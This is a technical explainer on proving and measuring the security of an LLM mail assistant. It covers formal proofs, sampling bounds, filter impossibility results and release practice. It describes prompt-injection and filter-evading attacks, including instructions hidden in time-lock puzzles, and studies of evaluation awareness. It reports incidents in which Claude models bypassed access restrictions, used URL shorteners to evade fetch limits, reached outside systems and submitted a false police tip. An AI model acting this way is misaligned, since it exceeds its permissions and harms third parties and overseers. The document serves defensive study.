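Dongol also excludes side channels, multi-agent systems, mistakes by the planner, and any tool whose reply depends on what the assistant sends it. For example, if an attacker runs a search engine, the assistant's query may contain private data, and the attacker can read it before writing the results.

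### Proofs about every program in a language

The LLMbda calculus covers some of the assistants that the fence theorem leaves out. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) proves noninterference for every program written in this small language, including programs that ask a model for new code and run it. Every value carries a label for secrecy and trust, as in FIDES, and so does the conversation with the model. Code that the model writes inherits the conversation's label, and the theorem holds whatever that code contains.

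This theorem does involve probabilities, but nobody needs to know their values. Take two runs that differ only in data an observer isn't allowed to see. If both always finish, the observer must see exactly the same distribution of results. If some runs stop early, perhaps because a check blocked them, the distributions may differ, but only by a limited amount:

difference ≤ (d₁ + d₂) / 2

where d₁ and d₂ are the probabilities that each run fails to finish, and the difference is the total variation distance. If the assistant fails to finish 2% of the time with one account number and 4% with another, the distributions differ by at most 3%. The guarantee is therefore weak for an assistant that often stops partway.

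A program may also relabel untrusted data as trusted, for instance to accept a category that a model assigned to an email. Garby and colleagues prove that this relabeling can't release a secret, whatever untrusted data the attacker chooses. Relabeling can still lead to a bad action, as when their agent Randori paid an attacker because a file contained an instruction to do so.

Everything is written in Lean, and the program that calls the model is the same one the theorems describe. This removes a common gap between a proved design and the code that people run. The guarantees still depend on developers labeling each data source correctly and putting a check on each sensitive tool. The proofs also treat all data sources as part of the program. Randori's bank and files were simulated inside the language, so a real mail server would need additional arguments.

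### Containment proofs for skills

A skill is a package of instructions and scripts that an agent loads to do a particular job. Metere attaches to each skill a list of declared capabilities, such as reading files or contacting a website, and wants a proof that the skill never uses any others. Like the other proofs, this one assumes the model is an adversary.

The method has three parts. Without running the scripts, an analyser works out the largest set of effects they could have. A dispatch function handles all tool calls and rejects any that need an undeclared capability. A search looks for a short sequence of calls that could change something without a matching entry in the audit log. In Metere's worked example, a skill for summarising web pages declared two capabilities, but the analyser found that the script also used a third, writing files to a cache.

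Metere gives proof sketches but no machine-checked proof, and the sketches assume that the analyser misses nothing and that the agent's runtime software is correct. The main theorem is also stronger than its sketch supports. Under the theorem, every capability the model requests is on the list, even in refused calls. But the dispatch function can only refuse an undeclared request, not stop the model from making it. A weaker theorem, that no undeclared action takes place, would follow from the assumptions.

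The released software is further from the theorem. By default, its analyser scans scripts for text patterns, so it could miss an effect that a script produces in an unusual way. The software's search tries every sequence of calls, which Metere considers feasible for up to ten capabilities and eight calls, already over 200 million sequences. But the search is supposed to cover a buffer that typically holds about 100 calls.

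Containment also does little to limit what a permitted call contains. Metere calculates that a compromised model can leak at most log₂(n + 1) bits per call, where n is the number of declared capabilities. This limit counts only which capability the model chose. With three capabilities it would be two bits, but an eight-digit account number in a permitted email carries about 27. A containment proof could rule out web requests by the mail assistant, but the assistant would still need rules on recipients and content.

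### Security games

The AIOracle framework takes its method from cryptography, where researchers define security as a game that an attacker tries to win. In this game, an AI system receives a prompt and some context and returns a result. A predicate φ is true if the result is acceptable and false otherwise. The attacker wins by making φ false. Different versions of the game let the attacker see the model, alter its training data or write part of its context.

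The framework's main theorem concerns a system with two components. One proposes results and the other accepts or rejects them, each responsible for part of φ. If both are secure, so is the combination, and their failure rates at most add up. When nobody is attacking, components that work with probabilities p₁ and p₂ give a system that works with probability at least

p₁ + p₂ − 1

With probabilities of 0.99 and 0.98, the bound is 0.97. It doesn't require the two components to fail independently, so it is safer than multiplying the probabilities.

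The theorem assumes that each component is secure by itself, which is what a designer most needs to know. If both components are LLMs, the evidence for this has to come from outside the theorem. Nobody can write φ as a program, since it includes whether an answer is useful, and the framework allows for this. The framework thus lets designers state claims precisely and combine them, but it doesn't show that any existing assistant is secure.

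| Approach | What is proved | What is assumed | Form of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fence theorem, Dongol | Injections reveal no secrets that the plan couldn't reveal anyway | A fixed plan, single-call injections and the seven deployment assumptions | Checked in Isabelle/HOL |
| LLMbda calculus, Garby and colleagues | Secret data doesn't affect public results, except through runs that fail to finish | Correct labels, checks on sensitive tools, data sources inside the program | Checked in Lean |
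| Skill containment, Metere | A skill uses only its declared capabilities | A correct runtime and an analyser that misses nothing | Sketches on paper |
| AIOracle framework | Two secure components make a secure system | Both components are secure | Written proof |

### Proving that the assistant is still useful

A monitor that denies every call still passes Dongol's security test, because the reference runs under the same monitor and loses the same abilities.

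One of the 25 agents, a realistic design that uses tags like CaMeL's, is secure against every behaviour of its quarantined model but never answers anyone. The quarantined model writes a reply after seeing both the user's private notes and an outsider's email, so the reply counts as private. The monitor then blocks it, even when it contains nothing from the notes.

Removing a tool can even change the verdict on a system from secure to insecure. Suppose the plan is meant to send a report to an outsider, and an injection makes the assistant reveal the same report by fetching a URL. This counts as secure under relative security, because the reference reveals the report too. If the designer removes only the mail tool, the reference reveals nothing, but the injection still works and now counts as a leak. The designer therefore has to check the whole system again after tightening any permission.

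Stricter rules also lowered task completion in tests. When Garby and colleagues stopped Randori from relabelling untrusted data, it completed 62.5% of banking runs with the model Qwen3.7-plus and no attack under way, down from 75%. The test used only 16 tasks, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

The AIOracle framework requires completeness, which means acceptable behaviour when nobody attacks, separately from security. A monitor that denies everything would fail the completeness requirement.

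Proofs can cover a small part of an assistant's usefulness. For a monitor that requires approval of each exact message, Dongol proves that every approved reply eventually goes out, provided the model doesn't obey injections forever. But the proof doesn't establish whether the reply was worth sending. To find out how often the inbox summary leaves out an urgent message, the designer has to run the assistant on realistic mail and count the omissions.

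## Estimating how often the model itself will fail

Suppose the designer runs the inbox summary on 1,000 realistic inboxes and it never omits an urgent message. The true failure rate may still be above zero, because 1,000 tests can easily miss a rare failure. If each summary fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

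upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

If 1,000 tests produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.3%. A service that writes a million summaries a day could therefore omit an urgent message up to 3,000 times a day. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure.

A similar calculation works when some tests fail. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard method for finding the range of failure rates compatible with the observed count. With 10 omissions in 1,000 tests, the one-sided 95% upper bound is about 1.7%, which is low enough to support a guarantee of at most 2%. A run of 149 tests with no omissions would support the same guarantee. The paper uses a two-sided interval, which also bounds the rate from below, so its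 upper bound for 1,000 tests without a failure is slightly more cautious, at 0.37%.

### When a sampling bound holds

The tests have to be independent. In the browser test of Claude Fable 5.1, none of 1,100 attacks got past the safeguards, which would give an upper bound of 0.27% on the success rate if the attempts were independent. But the testers made ten attempts at each of 110 scenarios, and a scenario that resists one attempt will probably resist the next. If we count each scenario once, we can conclude only that at least one of ten such attempts would succeed in at most 2.7% of similar scenarios.

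The test inputs also have to resemble real use, and an attacker deliberately sends inputs that don't. If a hostile wording appears in only one in a million of the emails the designer samples from, a thousand tests have a 0.1% chance of including it. The 0.3% bound is then correct for ordinary mail but doesn't cover an attacker who uses that wording in every email.

Even for ordinary mail, the bound applies only to the settings tested. Nazeri and colleagues sampled one model's responses to a single prompt at two temperatures and saw no harmful responses at 0.7 and four at 1.0.

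The bound also depends on how well the grader, human or automated, detects failed summaries. If a grader notices only half of the omissions, a bound of 0.3% on the omissions it finds means the true rate could be as high as 0.6%. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) warns that a safety claim is only as sound as the evaluation behind it.

### When the model suspects a test

Even a test with realistic inputs can mislead if the model behaves differently when it infers that it is being tested. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* reports that some models comply more readily with harmful requests when they detect an evaluation and real consequences seem absent. Others may behave better to score well, so a designer can't easily tell in advance whether a test will overestimate or underestimate the failure rate.

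*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks in safety tests with how they made similar decisions in real use. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct objective or a false one shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions.

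peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found a case where the error goes the other way. In a task designed to tempt models to cheat, Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut on 34% of runs. After peralice added one line describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For Fable 5.1, the same line lowered it only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work tentative, and it covers one line in one environment. It may also be compatible with the OpenAI result, because the added line hinted at what the benchmark measured.

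In Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, readings of the model's internal state suggested that in 43% of transcripts the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company published little about whether this made the model's behaviour look better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, a designer can't correct a measured failure rate for this effect. More tests of the same kind don't help, because they only make the estimate of the model's behaviour under test more precise.

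### Exact bounds for one prompt

Much of the work in sampling goes into repeated responses. A response with probability 0.6 will appear about 600 times in 1,000 samples. If the designer can read the model's probabilities, they need to check each response only once.

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) presents a program, also called BEAVER, that explores the tree of possible responses to a single prompt. The designer supplies a rule that software can apply to any complete response. The program then computes lower and upper bounds on the probability that the model's response will satisfy the rule.

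Suppose the mail assistant answers a meeting request, and the rule is that the reply must not mention the user's therapy appointment. Each phrase counts as a single token here to keep the tree small. The model starts with "Free" with probability 0.8 or "Busy" with probability 0.2. After BEAVER extends each by one token, the tree has five branches.

| Branch | Probability | Status |
|---|---|---|
| "Free at three." | 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60 | Satisfies the rule |
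| "Free after therapy." | 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.16 | Violates it |
| "Free", then anything else | 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 | Unexplored |
| "Busy with therapy." | 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.14 | Violates it |
| "Busy", then anything else | 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.06 | Unexplored |

Responses that satisfy the rule have a total probability of 0.6, and those that violate it have 0.3. The remaining 0.1 could satisfy or violate the rule. The probability that the model satisfies the rule is therefore between 0.6, if all of the remainder violates it, and 0.7, if none does. These bounds always hold, so they need no confidence level.

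BEAVER always explores the most probable open branch, here "Busy" followed by anything else. If most of that branch's probability belongs to the harmless reply "Busy then.", which has probability 0.05, the lower bound rises to 0.65. The designer can stop at any point and keep the bounds reached so far. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no method that builds the tree one step at a time can resolve every branch above a chosen probability with fewer runs of the model.

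Nazeri and colleagues also search the tree, but they add up the probabilities of only the harmful responses they find. They use patterns in the model's internal state to steer the search towards such responses. Even if those patterns mislead the search, the total can't exceed the true probability of harm. Their method can therefore prove that a prompt is risky, even when ordinary sampling finds no harmful response, but it can't prove that a prompt is safe.

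### What BEAVER found

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three tasks. Each task had 300 prompts that combined a request with instructions meant to make the model misbehave. They called a prompt risky if the model satisfied the rule with probability below 0.9, and safe otherwise. In the toy example, the upper bound of 0.7 is enough to certify the prompt as risky.

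| Task | What violates the rule | Prompts certified risky, all five models | Compared with sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | An email address from a leaked set | 768 of 1,500 | About the same |
| Code | A known insecure pattern | 592 of 1,500 | 1.2 times as many |
| Toxicity | Text that a classifier rates as toxic | 969 of 1,500 | 7.6 times as many |

BEAVER needed fewer model runs than the sampling method on all three tasks. The gain was largest for toxicity, probably because toxic responses come in many wordings. Once the start of a response is toxic, BEAVER can rule out every continuation at once, whereas the sampling method removes only the exact response it drew.

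That sampling method is a weak baseline, though. To guarantee its result, it counts only the exact probabilities of the distinct responses sampled. A designer who accepts a small chance of error can use ordinary statistics instead. If seven of ten sampled responses are toxic, the designer can be more than 99.9% confident that the model violates the rule over 10% of the time. The factor of 7.6 therefore doesn't mean that BEAVER finds 7.6 times as many risky prompts as an ordinary statistical test would.

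For rare failures, sampling can give a tighter bound than BEAVER. On the toxicity prompts, BEAVER's lower and upper bounds for the smallest model were 22 percentage points apart on average. If a thousand sampled responses to a prompt included no failures, they would bound the failure rate for that prompt at 0.3%, with 95% confidence. BEAVER does better when a few responses account for nearly all the probability. On the privacy task, where the model only had to complete an email address, the bounds for the same model were 0.4 points apart on average.

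Wadhwa and colleagues also used BEAVER to test whether a reasoning model's answer follows from the reasoning it writes first. They sampled reasoning texts from two models and kept those whose draft code passed the security rule. For 22% of these texts from one model and 49% from the other, BEAVER certified the final answer as risky. In the cases they inspected, the draft had stopped just before the insecure line, so a designer who read only the reasoning would miss the problem.

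### From one prompt to many

A bound for one prompt doesn't apply to another. The mail assistant's prompt includes the email it is reading, so each new email changes the probabilities and requires a new calculation.

To estimate the share of prompts that are risky, Wadhwa and colleagues run BEAVER on a random sample and apply the Clopper–Pearson interval to the number certified risky. The bounds for each prompt are exact, but the estimate for all the prompts is statistical. For each of the five models, they could say with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the privacy prompts were risky. The corresponding figures were 27% for code and 14% for toxicity. Prompts that BEAVER can't settle count as not risky, so the true share may be higher than the top of the interval.

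The result covers only the collection of prompts the researchers drew from, and an attacker can write a prompt that isn't in it. Their 10,000 privacy prompts came from 50 requests, each combined with 200 variations of one set of misleading instructions.

BEAVER has other limitations for a mail assistant. It needs the model's probability for each next token, so it works for open-weight models and for companies testing their own, but not for a designer whose provider returns only text. The tests capped responses at 16 or 32 tokens, which is too short for most inbox summaries, and the number of branches grows quickly with length. The main results are for sampling at temperature 1, so a designer who uses other settings has to run the verification again.

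The bounds are exact for the probabilities BEAVER receives, but rounding on a busy server can change those probabilities slightly from run to run. When Wadhwa and colleagues repeated the same verification, between three and six of 300 verdicts changed.

BEAVER's approach fits best where the model chooses among a few answers. If a quarantined model must answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether an email contains a meeting request, one run of the model gives the exact probability of each answer. The designer still can't know those probabilities in advance for future emails.

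### Certified robustness to small changes

Certified robustness guarantees a result for every input within a defined distance of a known one, including inputs nobody has tested. For example, the guarantee might cover every version of a prompt with up to 20 extra tokens.

The erase-and-check method protects a filter that detects harmful prompts. Suppose the filter recognises a harmful request, but an attacker hides it by adding up to 20 tokens at the end. The method removes the last token, then the last two, and so on up to 20, and runs the filter on each version. One version is the original request, so the filter must catch it. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) proves guarantees of this kind for text added at the end, inserted as a block or scattered through the prompt.

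The guarantee requires many more checks when the attacker has more freedom over where to place tokens. If the attacker can add up to 20 tokens only at the end of a prompt, the method needs 21 checks. If the attacker can scatter three tokens anywhere in a 100-token prompt, it has to check over 166,000 versions. Each extra check is another chance to flag a harmless prompt by mistake, and the paper reports more such errors as the number of erased tokens grows.

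Another method, SmoothLLM, makes several copies of a prompt, changes some characters in each at random, and goes with the majority of the model's responses. The idea is that many computer-generated attacks end in a strange string of characters that stops working after a few changes. If the attack fails on each of N copies independently with probability α, and N is odd, then

P(attack fails overall) = Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)^(N − t)

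where the sum runs over every t greater than N/2. The original guarantee, restated in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), assumes that changing at least k characters of the string always breaks the attack. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) assumes only that such an attack still works with probability at most ε. If 95% of copies have enough changes and ε is 0.1, then α is at least 0.95 × 0.9, or 0.855. With five copies, the attack fails at least 97.6% of the time.

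Both guarantees depend on the attack being fragile. An email that asks for employee records in ordinary business prose can still work after a few typing errors. If it works on 90% of the altered copies, α is only 0.1, and the majority vote stops it less than 1% of the time.

Such bounds don't cover free-form attacks, because the sender of an email can choose all of its words and its length instead of making small changes to a known text. A guarantee about 20 added tokens gives no protection against an email of 500 new ones, and raising the limit to 500 would mean erasing the whole message. Certified robustness is more useful when part of the input is fixed, for example against slight variations on a known fraudulent email.

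### Behaviours that keep some probability

Some researchers have tried to prove that no amount of training or filtering can make a model safe against every input. Their results are informative, but each holds only under particular assumptions.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, describe a model as a mixture of a well-behaved component and a badly behaved one:

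P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

Here α is the weight of the badly behaved component, P₋, before the model has read anything. It may be tiny after safety training. Each sentence typical of P₋ makes that component a more likely source of the text so far, so the model gives it more weight when choosing the next sentence. Enough such sentences make the whole model behave like P₋. They prove that a prompt of

(1/β) (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

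sentences is enough, where β measures how easily the two components can be told apart, and ε is how close the model's behaviour score must come to that of the bad component, at worst.

Because the formula uses a logarithm, an attacker needs only a few more sentences to elicit much rarer behaviour. In experiments with Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimated log(1/α) at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20. With log(1/α) at 18, β at 5 and ε at 0.1, the formula gives just over four sentences. If training made the bad behaviour a million times rarer, the attacker would need fewer than three more sentences. Generating 1,000 responses and keeping the best-behaved one would add between one and two sentences.

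In one experiment, a prompt of about three sentences was enough to change the behaviour of Llama 2 13B. The researchers couldn't extract a bad component from the model, so they trained a second model to stand in for it. The results match their theory and give it some support, but they don't establish that newer models are mixtures of good and bad components. The theorem also requires the bad component to stay bad after any prompt and to remain distinguishable from the good one. Softmax gives every token some probability, but this alone doesn't meet those conditions. If training removed the bad component completely, the theorem would no longer apply.

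For a restricted assistant, the theorem shows at most that some email could make the model write a request for the attacker's page, not that the software would carry it out. Proofs such as Dongol's, which cover every model behaviour in a stated class, already allow for a model that obeys the attacker. Wolf and colleagues suggest that limiting prompt length could help in theory, but an assistant that refused emails longer than four sentences would have little practical use.

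### The limits of filters

A filter could instead try to block the hostile email before the model reads it. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for some models, no filter can do this reliably if it runs much faster than the model.

Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which its creator can set quickly but others can solve only after a long computation. The puzzle they use asks for

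r^(2ᵗ) mod n

where n is the product of two large primes. The attacker chose the primes and can use them as a shortcut. Anyone else is believed to need about t steps, one after another.

The attacker encrypts a harmful instruction, using the answer to a puzzle as the key. The attacker then hides the puzzle and the encrypted instruction in the many random word choices that go into writing an innocent-looking message. The model recovers both from the wording, solves the puzzle, decrypts the instruction and follows it. A filter that runs faster than the model doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, and without the answer it can't tell the message from an innocent one.

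The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, that the filter has much less computing time than the model, and that the filter can't inspect the model's weights while in use. It also applies to a model that Ball and colleagues constructed to decode such messages. They admit that its behaviour may be contrived, but point out that attackers have exploited flaws that once seemed contrived, including one used in 2016 to steal over $60 million in the cryptocurrency Ethereum. This is a reason to take the result seriously, but it doesn't show that any current model would solve a puzzle hidden in an email.

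Two further theorems cover stronger filters, but in both, the model uses a secret key to help the attacker. A fourth covers filters that check the model's output. It constructs a model whose harmful outputs no efficient filter can distinguish from safe ones, even if the filter runs longer than the model.

Ball and colleagues' conclusion that nobody can make an AI system safe by adding filters around it is too broad for the mail assistant. They concede that filtering outputs is trivial when harm is easy to recognise, and a runtime monitor can easily recognise a message to a forbidden recipient without detecting the hostile email that caused the request. The output theorem is more relevant to the inbox summary, because a filter that can't check the facts may be unable to distinguish a misleading summary from an accurate one.

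*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves that a defence that rewrites prompts before the model sees them can't make every output safe if it leaves safe prompts unchanged and turns similar prompts into similar rewrites. The proof treats prompts as points in a connected space, where any path from a safe prompt to an unsafe one crosses a boundary. The defence can't change a prompt on that boundary without also changing safe prompts next to it. The theorem doesn't apply to a monitor that abruptly denies a tool call, because that isn't a rewriting defence of this kind.

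*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) applies more closely to a restricted assistant. It argues that no fixed policy can block every attack that depends on context without also blocking some legitimate requests. Suppose someone emails from an unfamiliar address, claiming to be a colleague who has changed accounts, and asks when the user is free. If the assistant can't check whether the sender is the colleague or an impostor, it has to treat both alike, so it either gives the calendar to the impostor or refuses the colleague.

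The paper doesn't prove that such pairs always exist, because that depends on what the assistant can verify. In this example, a message through the colleague's old account might show who is writing. Otherwise, the designer can allow replies only to addresses in the user's contacts. The impostor then learns nothing, but the colleague gets no answer until the user adds the new address.

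## Deciding on release and keeping the evidence valid

A release case is a written argument that an assistant is ready for its users. It sets out each claim the designer makes, the evidence for it, the assumption it rests on and the events that would invalidate it. Engineers in nuclear power and offshore oil write similar documents, called safety cases.

The example below uses invented test results for a mail assistant. The assistant summarises the inbox without access to its sending and fetching tools, then answers meeting requests in a new session.

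| Basis | Claim | Evidence | Assumption | What voids it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proved | While the assistant summarises the inbox, no email can make it send out the account number | Machine-checked proof about the monitor | Every tool call passes through the monitor, and the summary screen loads nothing from the web | A new tool, an edited rule, image previews |
| Proved | A meeting reply goes only to the verified sender of the request | Proof about the rule on recipients | The mail server verifies senders correctly | An edited rule, a new mail server |
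| Estimated | The summary omits an urgent message in at most 2% of inboxes | 10 omissions in 1,000 test inboxes | The test inboxes resemble users' mail, and graders notice omissions | A new model, new instructions, a new group of users |
| Estimated | An attacker with 200 attempts can make the summary misleading in at most 30% of scenarios | Adaptive testers succeeded in 6 of 40 scenarios | The testers are as capable as real attackers | A new model, a better attack method |
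| Judged | A misleading summary will seldom cost a user money | Review by security staff and a trial with 50 users | Users open the original email before they pay anyone | A real loss, a feature that acts on summaries |

The decision to release this assistant depends mostly on the last row. The proofs don't cover misleading summaries, and according to the fourth row, a patient attacker can often produce one. Whether that is acceptable depends on what users do next, and the trial is weak evidence of what they will do. Even if all 50 users in the trial opened the original email, the sampling bound would still allow for up to about 6% of users in general not opening it, and people in a trial may be more careful than usual.

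The designer should write down the acceptable limits before running the tests, because a limit is tempting to relax once the assistant has missed it. If one claim fails, the designer may still be able to release a narrower product. For example, the assistant could summarise mail only from the user's contacts and list everything else by sender and subject. That would make it harder for a stranger to plant a misleading summary, but it would also make the inbox less useful.

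### Which evidence survives a change

A new model version invalidates every measured rate, because the rates describe the old model's outputs. A proof that covers any output the model could give remains valid, but the designer should check its conditions, since some may concern the model. For example, Dongol's fence theorem assumes that a model obeying an injection makes one tool call at a time, and a new model might request several at once. The monitor would still deny each call, but the theorem as stated wouldn't cover the case.

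| Change | Proofs about the monitor | Measured rates | What to redo before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model version | Stand | Void | All measurements, including adaptive attacks |
| New wording in the developer's instructions | Stand | Void | All measurements |
| New tool | Void until they cover it | Void | The proofs, then all measurements |
| Edited rule | Void | Task completion and attack rates void | The proofs, then those two measurements |
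| Image previews on the summary screen | First claim void, although the monitor is unchanged | Omission rate stands | Review of the proof's assumptions |
| Better attack method | Stand | Attack rate void | Adaptive attacks |
| New group of users | Stand | Omission rate void | Omissions on a sample of their mail |

Adding a tool can change the measured rates even if the assistant never uses it, because the tool's description becomes part of the model's context and can change the probability of every output. Editing a rule can invalidate a proof even when the edit makes the rule stricter, as Dongol's example of removing the mail tool showed.

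Rechecking a machine-checked proof takes little effort because a computer does it. The designer can set up the build process to reject any release in which the monitor's code or rules differ from the version in the proof. A person still has to review the proof's assumptions.

A provider may change the model behind a name without announcing it, and users' mail changes with the seasons. A small daily test can catch large shifts. Suppose the assistant normally omits an urgent message from 1% of inboxes. The designer tests it on 200 new inboxes each day and sets an alarm to sound at six or more omissions. False alarms will occur about once every two months. If the omission rate rises to 5%, the alarm will sound on about 94% of days. If it rises only to 2%, the alarm will sound on about one day in five, so the designer should also add up the results over several weeks.

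Adaptive attack tests cost too much to run daily. A reasonable schedule is to repeat them before each model change, whenever researchers publish a stronger attack method, and when the last result reaches a fixed expiry date.

### A false tip to the police

On July 18, 2026, during a test at Anthropic, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about open homicide cases. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model filled out the tip form as if it might know something about a murder listed there. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes the text: "I may have information regarding this case."

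The police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on October 7 (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026), 81 days after it was submitted. They later found it in the website's records, where it had been marked as spam and had never reached an investigator. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticised the company for taking two months to report it.

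This failure involved no attacker, so a low attack success rate would not have indicated the risk. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists it among several kinds of unintended action, all of which the company considers to have had minimal real-world impact. In other cases, Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or got around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic calls most of these behaviours "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. The company says many of the tasks were ambiguous or impossible (Europa Press, *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA*, 2026).

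The mail assistant could fail in the same way. If the calendar server is down when the user asks the assistant to answer a meeting request, a persistent model might guess a free time and send it. The rules would allow the reply because it would go to the verified sender and contain no link or account number. The release case therefore needs another estimated claim, that the assistant stops and tells the user when it can't finish a task. The designer can support this claim by giving the assistant impossible tasks on a simulated mail server and counting how often it stops.

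Claude also used URL-shortening services to get around limits in its fetch tool. A shortened address redirects to another one, so checking only the first address doesn't show where the request will end up. The mail assistant is allowed to fetch only addresses the user typed, but its fetch tool should also refuse redirects to other sites or have the monitor check each new address.

After the review that uncovered these actions, Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It had already done this for some of the riskiest cybersecurity evaluations. According to Europa Press, the wider cut will last until the company confirms that its safeguards and monitoring can stop such behaviour. Anthropic is also changing its training to make further misbehaviour less likely.

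Cutting off the internet is the stronger of the two measures because it works whatever the model outputs, provided the connection is actually cut. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four earlier incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. A designer who relies on isolation should test it before each run by trying to reach an outside address from inside the environment.

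### Logs that someone can search

A log must include the context, tool results, model version and any sampling seed to allow exact replay on a deterministic server. It should also record each of the monitor's decisions and the version of the monitor's rules. The assistant must not be able to edit the log, and few people should be able to read it because it contains private mail.

Logging a failure doesn't ensure that anyone finds it. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations and found three of the four incidents. The search had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. The company discovered this in August, while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator, and then found the fourth incident, which had happened in January.

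It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

The first search went wrong partly because nobody had a reliable list of which runs were connected. The designer of the mail assistant can avoid this by having the software record which tools and network addresses were available in each run, which makes it easy to select every run that could have sent mail. A model can help read the results, but like any LLM judge, it is exposed to the hostile emails in them, so it should have no tools. Ordinary software should do the checks that don't require judgement, such as comparing recipients with the user's contacts.

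### Limits, delays and withdrawal

A limit on volume controls how much damage can accumulate before anyone notices. With a limit of 20 emails a day, a faulty assistant can send at most 20 if someone stops it the same day, but up to 1,620 if it runs for 81 days. Such a limit wouldn't have prevented the false tip, which took only one submission.

Spending needs a limit too, because a hostile email or a failing tool can keep the assistant repeating the same step, and every model call costs money. The designer can cap spending per request and per day. An attacker might use up the allowance to block the user's work, so it helps to give each sender a separate share.

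Delays give people time to catch an error. The mail software can hold each reply for ten minutes and show the user a button to cancel it. This does little good if the user isn't looking, so longer delays make sense for messages that go out at night. Other actions can be made reversible. The assistant can move a message to the trash instead of deleting it, and the calendar can keep the previous version of a meeting. However, a leak of private data can't be undone once an outsider has read it.

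Someone also has to be able to stop the assistant quickly. The most reliable way is to revoke its credentials at the mail server, which doesn't depend on the model following an instruction to stop. The designer should rehearse this, since a forgotten copy of the software sometimes still has valid credentials.

Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI has introduced monitoring that alerts its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and pauses the model automatically if they can't resolve the alert in that time. An assistant that sends mail could do a lot of harm in half an hour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks a suspicious tool call before the call runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

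Anthropic introduced the classifier after the cybersecurity incidents, not in response to the false tip. It checks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. Haiku 4.5 was supposed to visit websites, so such a classifier might well have let the tip through. A rule blocking all form submissions on real websites would have stopped it.

The designer should decide before release whom to notify of an error, how, and how soon. For a wrongly sent email, that means the user and the recipient, and possibly a data protection authority. The deadline should run from the first credible sign of a problem, because a full investigation can take months. Outsiders often won't find an error unless they are told. The Philadelphia police had the false tip in their website's records but had no reason to look for it.

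### What the EU AI Act and NIST expect

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Each of the three comes with its own duties:

- **Accuracy:** the instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and the metrics behind it.
- **Robustness:** the system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, which may involve backups or fail-safe plans.
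- **Cybersecurity:** the system must resist outsiders who try to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, this includes measures against inputs designed to make the model err, a description that fits prompt injection.

These duties don't apply yet. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) explains that a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the rules will now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems for listed uses in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law.

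An ordinary mail assistant is probably not high-risk, but a version sold to recruiters for sorting job applications probably would be, since recruitment is a listed use. The Act also has a grace period for systems already on the market when the rules start to apply, but a significant design change ends it. A provider should therefore keep a record of design changes for legal as well as technical reasons.

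The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes voluntary guidance, and its work on agents is more specific about attacks. In January 2025, its AI safety institute published tests of indirect prompt injection, which it calls "agent hijacking", on the AgentDojo benchmark. New attacks written for the agent under test raised the success rate from 11% to 81%. In a separate comparison, repeating each attack 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. These results support testing with adaptive attackers and repeated attempts, which Article 15 doesn't spell out.

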